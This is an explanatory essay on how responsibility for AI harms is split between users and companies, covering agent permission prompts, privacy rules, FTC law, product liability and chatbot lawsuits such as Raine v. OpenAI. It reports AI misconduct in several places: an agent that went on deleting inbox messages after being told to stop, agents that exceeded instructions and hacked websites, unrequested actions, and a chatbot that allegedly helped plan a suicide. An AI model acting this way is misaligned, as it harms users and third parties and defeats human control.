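AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software, and many ask the user's permission before they act. These requests seem to give users more control than privacy settings do, because each one covers a specific action that is about to happen. But a user may have to answer dozens of them an hour.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% among testers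 who had already seen 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is still very large. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also more common with manual approval (6.3% of sessions) than with the automated check (2.4%). However, those users had chosen which of the two to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

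Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people approve without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 user-study participants said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt had not given enough information in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine while the script contains commands that the user never sees.

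These studies mostly concern people who are used to software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

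One group had to review every action, and approved 40% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions they hadn't requested. People in all three groups nevertheless felt highly in control.

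Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but fairly harmless. Yan also recruited extra participants for the third group only, so the comparison between groups was not fully randomized. It is more worrying that 12 of the 34 people who had to approve every action let the assistant read private messages, and that people's sense of control was no guide to how well they were doing.

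A user's instructions may not restrain an agent either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A limit is reliable only if the software around the agent enforces it.

Better prompts could help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users whether they can undo an action, so they can focus on the ones they can't. Asking about larger decisions may also work better than asking about each small one. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of its individual requests but 39% of its plans, which suggests that people exercise control when a question is worth their time.

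In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It has taken back part of a job it had given to users. But under its consumer terms of October 2025, a subscriber would still be responsible for a harmful action that Anthropic's check allowed without asking her.

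### Rules instead of choices

In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) go further than Solove's earlier work and argue that privacy law should give up the goal of putting individuals in control of their data. They think users behave much like the people in Franz Kafka's fiction, who submit to authorities that don't have to force them and then blame themselves for what follows. They also think people given control will give it up for convenience. They cite a study in which people often blamed themselves when others used their data in unexpected ways. Companies benefit from this, because they can offer choices that hardly anyone can manage and then blame users for the results.

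They argue that AI weakens individual control further because a company can draw conclusions about one person from patterns in data about millions of others. If people who write like a loan applicant tend to miss payments, a lender might turn her down even though she has kept her own finances private. Changing her account settings would not affect what the lender has learned from other people's data.

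Solove and Hartzog would instead limit what organisations may collect, use and disclose, whether or not people consent. They would also make companies that hold personal data fiduciaries, which could not act against the interests of the people who trust them. Under that duty, a chatbot company could not use what a user told it about her debts to steer her towards an expensive loan, even if she had agreed to this in the settings.

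The claim that people willingly surrender control is too sweeping, and Kafka's work is weak evidence of how consumers behave. The programmers who rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, for example, did not surrender control. Solove's earlier argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a gloomy view of human nature. Even careful people couldn't control what their data reveals once it is combined.

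One argument for giving users choices is that people value them. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, all 16 participants preferred a system that applied their own limits to one in which an AI model decided when to ask them, in cases where the two disagreed. Even with such a tiny sample, this is a good reason to offer choices, but it doesn't justify relying on them for safety, since participants in Yan's study felt in control while approving actions they had never requested.

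Preferences also differ. One user may want a chatbot to remember her disability so that she doesn't have to explain it every time, while another would find this intrusive. Solove takes this point seriously, and his structural criticisms don't undermine it when people can see what they are choosing and change their minds later. A user can try memory for a week and turn it off if she dislikes it, but she can't try out five years of data storage in the same way.

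Good defaults preserve these differences and require much less effort from users. If companies trained only on the conversations of people who opted in, everyone else would be protected without reading anything, which would largely solve the problem of scale for that one decision. Most people would probably keep the default, like the Swiss electricity customers who stayed on the green tariff. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for most users, and at present that is usually the company that wants the data. Defaults help less with aggregation, because people who opt in still can't foresee what their conversations will reveal.

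Notices are also worth keeping, even if few users read them. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* argues that disclosure can support people's control over their data even when the law no longer treats it as a basis for consent. Researchers and journalists can use notices on everyone's behalf. King and colleagues, for example, could compare six companies' policies only because the policies were published. Regulators can also hold a company to what it has published.

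Solove found paternalism the hardest objection. If consent often means little, the obvious alternative is for the law to decide, but this takes the choice away from people who understand the risks and want to accept them. The objection is strong against banning memory, which many people find useful. It is much weaker against requiring companies to remove names before training or delete old conversations that users no longer want, because it is hard to see whose freedom this would restrict.

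Before a rule takes effect, lawmakers could also estimate how much work a new right or setting will give people, and Corren's *The Consent Burden* proposes a procedure for doing so. For a parental control, the estimate would include the time parents need to set it up for each product a child uses and to recheck it after each update. A regulator could then compare that with the company's cost of making the safer setting the default for every child.

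## How consumer and product law divides responsibility

Long before AI, courts and regulators handling disputes over advertisements, tyres and cigarette lighters had to decide how much care companies can expect from customers. They now apply the same rules to chatbots. A user's failure to check an answer matters under most of these rules, but it seldom decides a case on its own.

In an invented case, a woman in the United States with flu asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can take a cold powder with the painkillers she is already taking. The chatbot wrongly answers that full doses of both are safe. Both products contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), and four days later she is in hospital with liver damage. The company advertises "health answers you can rely on", but it also tells users, in a line under the chat box, to check important information. Both packets list their ingredients,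 and she didn't compare them.

### What a reasonable consumer would believe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a company can fail either one.

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the company actually deceived anyone.

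Under this policy, the FTC looks at the overall impression a message gives, and it accepts that reasonable consumers may read only the headline and not the small print. It also warned that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure" a deceptive message. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It judges drug advertisements aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A company can therefore expect more checking from some customers than from others.

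The flu patient's best evidence of deception is the advertisement, and her case would be much weaker without it. If the company had no good grounds for promising reliable health answers, the disclaimer under the chat box probably wouldn't protect the company, because the promise came first and the FTC normally treats health claims as material. Similarly, the clause about "entertainment purposes" in Microsoft's old Copilot terms would do little to correct marketing that presented Copilot as a tool for work.

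The FTC is slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because their sellers depend on repeat business. Many chatbots are free and people use them daily, but users often can't tell whether an answer is right, so this reason for restraint is weak for chatbots.

Several recent FTC cases concern exaggerated claims about AI. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the agency acted against DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and against Workado for overstating the accuracy of its AI-detection tool. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service. State attorneys general are also using older consumer protection, licensing, privacy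 and advertising laws against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). These cases can stop a company from overselling its product, but they don't require the product to be accurate.

The FTC proposed a broader theory in July 2026 in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a system's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The company may be able to avoid this by being truthful about what its model is designed to do. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the theory rests on the view that consumers reasonably expect accurate, objective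 and useful answers, within the limits of the technology.

Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, objects that the FTC identified no deceived consumers and argues that what the agency calls steering is editing, which the US Constitution protects. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) is more sympathetic. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company designed it to pursue unexpected aims, but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the agency's established approach.

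The proposal would not help the flu patient, because her chatbot made an ordinary mistake and nobody steered it. But it assumes that reasonable people expect accurate answers. If that is right, an AI company can't easily argue that a reasonable person would have distrusted the answers.

### Whether the user could have avoided the harm

A practice can be unfair even if the company told the truth. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC set out three requirements, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. The injury must be substantial, the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it.

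Financial losses and risks to health can count as substantial harm, and so can a small harm to many people. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count, which could be an obstacle in cases about companion apps. When the FTC weighs harm against benefits, it also considers the burden a remedy would place on the company and society, such as extra paperwork or less innovation. A chatbot that helps millions of people and occasionally hurts someone would not automatically fail the FTC's test.

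The third requirement comes closest to the claim that the user should have known better. The FTC starts by assuming that consumers compare the alternatives and reject the bad ones, so regulators should not second-guess their choices. It steps in mainly when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Its examples include sellers who withhold important performance information or never produce it, and sellers who promote fraudulent cures to cancer patients. In an example of outright coercion, salesmen took apart home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services.

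In a footnote to the statement, the FTC conceded that people could in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring independent experts to test every product before buying it. But this may be too expensive to be practicable, so failing to do it doesn't count against them. Checking every answer from a chatbot looks similarly impracticable, since it would take the office worker in the earlier example 250 hours a year.

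The FTC's rule on home insulation is a useful precedent. It required sellers to disclose how well their insulation performed on a standard test. The agency reasoned that without a standard measure, buyers could not reasonably avoid a bad choice. People choosing a chatbot for health questions have much the same problem, since they cannot look up error rates measured in a common way. A similar rule for AI would help them choose between products, but it would not help them tell whether a particular answer is right.

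Unavoidable harm can also come from a contract. In the 1980s, an FTC rule restricted harsh terms in consumer loans, such as wage assignments, which let a lender take part of a borrower's pay without going to court. Lenders argued that the FTC had no power to get consumers "better bargains" unless the seller had deceived or coerced them or hidden important information. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule, accepting that borrowers could not reasonably avoid terms that were non-negotiable and standard across the industry. The terms that make chatbot users solely responsible for outputs are just as standard, but the FTC has made no similar rule about them.

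In the flu patient's case, the company would say that she could have avoided the injury by reading two packets, which would have cost her nothing and taken less than a minute. This is a good argument. She would reply that she asked the chatbot because she didn't know what to look for, and that its confident answer removed her reason to look. The FTC could reasonably decide either way. If neither packet had mentioned the danger, the company would have almost no argument.

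The patient cannot sue under the FTC Act herself, because only the agency enforces it. The agency has also used its unfairness power unevenly. An official said in a 2003 FTC speech that the agency had almost entirely avoided unfairness cases in the 1990s but had since returned to them.

The FTC is now investigating two of the largest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation in September, after technology companies disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that two weeks later the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. People whose websites are attacked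 by an agent are even less able to avoid the harm than the agent's users are.

### Why a warning does not replace a safe design

To get compensation, the flu patient would probably turn to product liability, which is mostly state law in the United States. Courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It isn't binding until a court adopts it. Under the *Restatement*, a product is defective if it departs from its intended design, is badly designed, or comes with inadequate instructions or warnings.

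A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts decide this with a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger a safer design would remove against its added cost and any loss of usefulness. They also consider the product's warnings and what its marketing led people to expect. Some states, including California, let claimants argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

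Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a year about combining medicines, and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a serious injury costing $200,000. The company could prominently warn users to compare the ingredients, and a quarter of those who would otherwise be hurt would do so. Or it could spend $500,000 a year to have the chatbot look up each medicine in a drug database. These figures are invented.

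| Design | Wrong answers a year | Serious injuries | Cost of injuries plus database |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice only | 20,000 | 20 | $4 million |
| Prominent warning about ingredients | 20,000 | 15 | $3 million |
| Database lookup | 2,000 | 2 | $0.9 million |

The lookup prevents $3.6 million of harm for $500,000, so the patient would have a strong case unless the lookup also made the chatbot much less useful, for example by making it refuse sensible questions. The prominent warning is still worth adding because it costs almost nothing and, combined with the lookup, would prevent about one more injury every two years than the lookup alone.

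The 1965 edition of the *Restatement* favored companies more. Under its comment j, a product that was safe if people followed the warning was not defective. The newer edition rejects this in comment l, which states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Users may not see a warning, be paying attention or have the motivation to follow it. A company generally has to design out a danger if it reasonably can, and a warning is normally enough only when there is no reasonable alternative design.

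In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, a 1998 Texas Supreme Court case, Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he leaned over it, inflating it on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against both leaning over it and using that size of rim, with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Martinez ignored the warning, but he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim and thought the sizes matched. The label also advised using a mounting machine, but his employer had not given him one that worked.

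His expert testified that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, would have prevented the explosion. Goodrich's competitors had adopted such a design by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after making this tyre. The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible, and the court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective. The dissenting judges thought the warning should have decided the case, because it was clear and few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. The majority replied that a jury could consider these points but did not have to find them decisive.

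California takes a similar approach. In a 1997 ruling excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, an appeals court explained that an adequate warning defeats a claim for failure to warn but is only one factor in a claim that a product's design is defective.

A developer's liability for a chatbot's errors will depend largely on which ones it could reasonably have prevented. A company may argue that some false answers are unavoidable in any language model, in which case a good warning might be enough. That argument weakens whenever a competitor releases a more accurate chatbot at a similar price, just as the rival tyres weakened Goodrich's defence.

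The patient could also claim that the warning was inadequate. If the company knew that its chatbot often made mistakes about combining medicines, it could have said so when she asked. But courts may find such claims too easy to make. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the *Restatement*, had earlier called the law on warnings little more than an "empty shell" that let weak claims reach a jury. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* adds that leaving out a warning can easily look negligent because adding one is so cheap, but that too many warnings confuse people or teach them to ignore them all. Liability for missing warnings could therefore lead AI companies to add more notices, whereas liability for bad design would give them a reason to fix the product.

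### Misuse and shared fault

Companies that are sued often raise a misuse defence, arguing that the harm came from improper use. The defence is weak if a careful maker would have expected that use. Makers must design for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, and it may be foreseeable that a user will ignore the warnings.

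In *Hernandez v. Tokai* (1999), a woman bought disposable cigarette lighters for her bar, her daughter took some home, and a small child used one to start a fire that badly burned the child's younger brother. The lighters were meant for adults, and both women knew they were dangerous for children. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that the maker could still be liable for leaving out a child-resistant mechanism if a safer design was available and the lighter's risks outweighed its usefulness to adults, according to LexPlug's summary, *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp*. On the same reasoning, a clause limiting a chatbot to adults would not automatically protect a company that knew children were using it.

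The flu patient hasn't misused anything, since the company invited health questions. Even if its terms had banned such questions, the company would know that people ask them all the time.

Her failure to read the packets could still cost her money. Most states apply comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's compensation by her share of the blame. If her losses came to $200,000 and a jury put 30% of the fault on her, she would receive $140,000. If it put 60% on her, she would get $80,000 in California but nothing in Minnesota, which bars claimants who are more at fault than the party they are suing.

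Steenson (1998) explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that some courts have refused to reduce a customer's compensation for failing to discover a defect, because she is entitled to expect a product without defects and should not have to inspect it. Minnesota's highest court took this view in 1977. Under such a rule, a developer could not reduce the damages it owed because a user had not checked for its chatbot's errors. But the *Restatement*'s preferred approach is to let juries weigh every kind of carelessness, and Steenson doubts that Minnesota's exception survived a 1978 change in the law.

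Courts sometimes place no blame on the injured person. Minnesota's highest court held that a hospital could not blame a patient who died by suicide on its locked psychiatric ward, because the hospital had taken on the duty to protect him from that danger. The court limited its ruling to similar facts. A chatbot company is an imperfect comparison because it has not admitted the user to its care, even if its software has detected that the user is suicidal.

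Under the *Restatement*, standard contractual disclaimers and limits on liability do not defeat or reduce a valid product liability claim for injury to a person. If courts apply this rule to chatbots, the $100 caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would not limit what a user could recover for a physical injury. But the rule covers only products, and AI companies dispute that chatbots are products.

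### Product, service or speech

The *Restatement* defines a product mainly as a physical object distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, can also count if they are distributed and used in a similar way, but services do not. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That description has some basis, because ChatGPT runs on the company's computers, changes often and writes a different reply for each user, much as an adviser would. Courts judge advisers by whether they took reasonable care.

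Unlike an adviser, who deals with one client at a time, a chatbot company releases the same design to millions of people who can't negotiate over it. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim against Character.AI go ahead. It treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design, such as its defaults and missing safeguards, and not the ideas it expressed. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, connect this ruling with lawsuits against social media companies over features such as endless scrolling. They are defence lawyers, and they warn that companies may now have to hand over internal safety tests even in cases they eventually win.

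Separating design from content helps people who complain that a chatbot encouraged dependence, but it does less for the flu patient, who was injured by false information. Courts have generally refused to hold publishers strictly liable for the information in books, partly to protect free speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which some courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. The patient would argue that the chatbot is more like a chart than a book, and that leaving out the drug database was a design choice.

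A claimant can compare how often two versions of a system make the same mistake. Developers may object that the usual design test doesn't fit because nobody can trace one bad sentence to a particular piece of programming, but this comparison doesn't require such tracing. She might still struggle to prove that the safer version would have answered her own question correctly, though if it removes 90% of such errors, it probably would have.

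The free-speech argument is broader. Fentonmiller points out that the Supreme Court has protected video games as speech and treated a platform's choices about what to present as editorial discretion. He worries that officials with the power to punish an inaccurate chatbot could also target a religious chatbot or a news outlet. Users also have an interest in hearing what a chatbot produces, whoever counts as the speaker. But a claim over a wrong dose doesn't punish an opinion, and doctors can be liable for careless advice even though they give it in words. A company would also have difficulty calling an answer its editorial choice while saying that it could not have predicted that answer. In the Character.AI case, the court allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

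Another possible defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The best argument for applying it to chatbots is that a model assembles its answers from other people's writing in response to the user's prompt, much as a search engine produces a summary. Without this protection, a company might have to defend a lawsuit over any of the billions of sentences its chatbot produces, and might respond by making the chatbot refuse useful questions.

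The stronger argument is that the company's own model composed the answer the flu patient received, so there is nobody else to hold responsible. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The National Law Review article also says the defence is very unlikely to succeed, partly because claimants now focus on design features. Section 230 would be more relevant if a chatbot had simply reproduced a passage from someone's website.

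If a court decided that the chatbot is not a product, the patient could still win a negligence claim if she showed that the company failed to take reasonable care. Steenson notes that the classification matters less in cases about design and warnings, because courts weigh risks and benefits there anyway. But the patient could not use the rule against contractual limits on liability for products, so she would need other grounds for setting aside the $100 cap.

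### The customer who didn't double-check

A small Canadian case about a chatbot was decided on negligence, not product liability. Hedley (2024) quotes the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, but the airline did not allow this and refused a refund. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

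Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt, and that the correct rule was on another page of its site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce the contract, Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports.

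The tribunal found Air Canada negligent and awarded $812.02. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes that the airline did not try to explain how the chatbot worked or why it was wrong, which made negligence easy to find. A company that came prepared to explain this might do better. Hedley calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, while Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a step forward from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

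The facts were also unusually favourable to the customer. Air Canada sets its own fares, so Moffatt had good reason to trust its website about them. The company in the flu patient's case doesn't set drug doses, and it told her to check. But it advertised reliable health answers, and a court could well think the company can't invite people to rely on its chatbot and then blame them for doing so.

### The European approach

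The European Union has settled one of the American disputes by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states implement through national law, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, even if they never used the product themselves. They can't claim for purely financial losses, so the directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's lost refund or the flat that the rental applicant in the earlier example didn't get.

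Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse by a child or by someone who isn't concentrating. According to the directive's introductory notes, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, though a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

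The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. A company can also be liable for failing to supply an update its software needs to stay safe.

A claim over a chatbot's answer could still be difficult, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A European flu patient would argue that her chatbot is software that did not work properly, but courts have not yet decided whether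 that is enough.

A 1993 European directive also protects consumers against unfair contract terms. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations at her expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on a company's liability for causing death or injury. European courts may therefore refuse to enforce some of the clauses that make chatbot users solely responsible. An unenforceable clause can still discourage people from complaining, because few know which terms a court would set aside.

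The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers will have to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. They will have to reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain and give the businesses using the system information and, where appropriate, training. Like comment l, this puts design before instructions. But these duties have not taken effect yet, and an ordinary consumer chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health.

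### Duties that don't depend on the user

Some newer American laws impose duties on AI companies before anyone is hurt. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and the company must publish it. These duties apply regardless of how a user behaves or what terms she agreed to.

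Other parts of SB 243 rely on notices. The company must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. The reminders are general warnings that leave the decision to the child. The knowledge requirement also weakens these protections, because a company that never checks ages may not know which users are children.

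New York also has a companion-chatbot law, which requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Connecticut has legislated too, in SB 5 (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Another California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else, including the user, was at fault.

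SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them, so they don't have to wait for a regulator to take up their case. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

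## Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Most lawsuits over the deaths or injuries of chatbot users are at an early stage. In the cases described here, judges have ruled on which court should hear a case or whether it can go ahead, but not on whether a chatbot caused the harm. Accounts of what the chatbots did therefore come mainly from the people suing. *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide, is the clearest example of a company using the misuse defence.

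### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to the insurance magazine Carrier Management, they allege that the chatbot helped their son plan his death and offered to help him write a note. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their main claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. They bring the design and warning claims under both negligence and strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful.

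The parents also say OpenAI had technology that it used to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. He had also written that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

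OpenAI also blamed misuse, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The terms required Adam, who was under 18, to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI relied on the terms' limit on liability and on Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

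The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming everyone else, even Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI says the parents quoted only selected parts of the conversations. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

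### How well the misuse defence fits

California's standard jury instructions make this defence hard to establish. The company has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the jury should therefore treat the misuse as the only cause of the harm.

OpenAI will struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a teenager discussing suicide with ChatGPT. It accepts users from the age of 13, and it probably banned self-harm in its rules because it expected some users to raise the subject. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate shows that such conversations are common, but OpenAI published it six months after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what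 the company knew at the time.

OpenAI has a better argument about the disguised requests. If the transcripts show that Adam worked persistently and skilfully to deceive the chatbot, a jury may have more sympathy for the company. But users have tried to trick chatbots for as long as chatbots have had safeguards, so a careful developer would expect this too. The family's case would be stronger still if the transcripts show that ChatGPT suggested how to reword a request.

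The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that ChatGPT often gave good advice but also suggest that it detected a possible danger more than 100 times. The parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI is therefore in a weaker position than in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. In that case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

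After detecting a danger, the company still has to decide what to do about it. If a detector caught 90% of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs in a given week, and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.1 million of the first group and 8 million of the second. (Both percentages are invented.) Only about one flagged person in eight would have shown those signs. Alerting the police to all nine million would be absurd, and ending every conversation could leave some people with nobody to talk to. But ChatGPT could refuse practical help with self-harm and keep talking supportively, which would do little harm to people flagged by mistake. Stronger action becomes easier to justify as warning signs accumulate, as they have for a user who has prompted dozens of referrals.

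After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts to parents if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. The Raines can use this as evidence that a safer design was possible. California courts don't normally let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of negligence, but the state's highest court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The announcement also weakens any argument that Adam's parents should have supervised him more closely, because they couldn't have used controls that didn't exist yet.

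Like the person in distress in Klyman's example, a teenager in crisis may be unable to follow the rules. California law compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so a jury could not hold Adam to an adult's standard. The state also generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die, which weakens any defence based on Adam's agreement to OpenAI's terms. But if OpenAI showed that he understood the safeguards and planned how to avoid them, a jury could reduce the compensation by his share of the fault.

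Causation is probably OpenAI's strongest argument. The parents have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, meaning more than a trivial or remote one, but not necessarily the only cause. His earlier suicidal thoughts would help OpenAI if they suggest that he would have died regardless of what the chatbot did. They would not rule out liability, because a company can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse.

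Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are usually not liable. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that pastors counselling a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot should have no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines could reply that their main complaint is that the chatbot gave practical help with planning a suicide, which is much worse than failing to make a referral.

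The transcripts will matter a great deal. A hundred referrals in 500 replies would mean ChatGPT kept urging Adam to get help. The same number in 10,000 replies might have had little effect, particularly if other replies helped him plan. The family's case would also be stronger if his plans became more definite after particular exchanges, while OpenAI's would be stronger if they were already definite before he mentioned them to ChatGPT.

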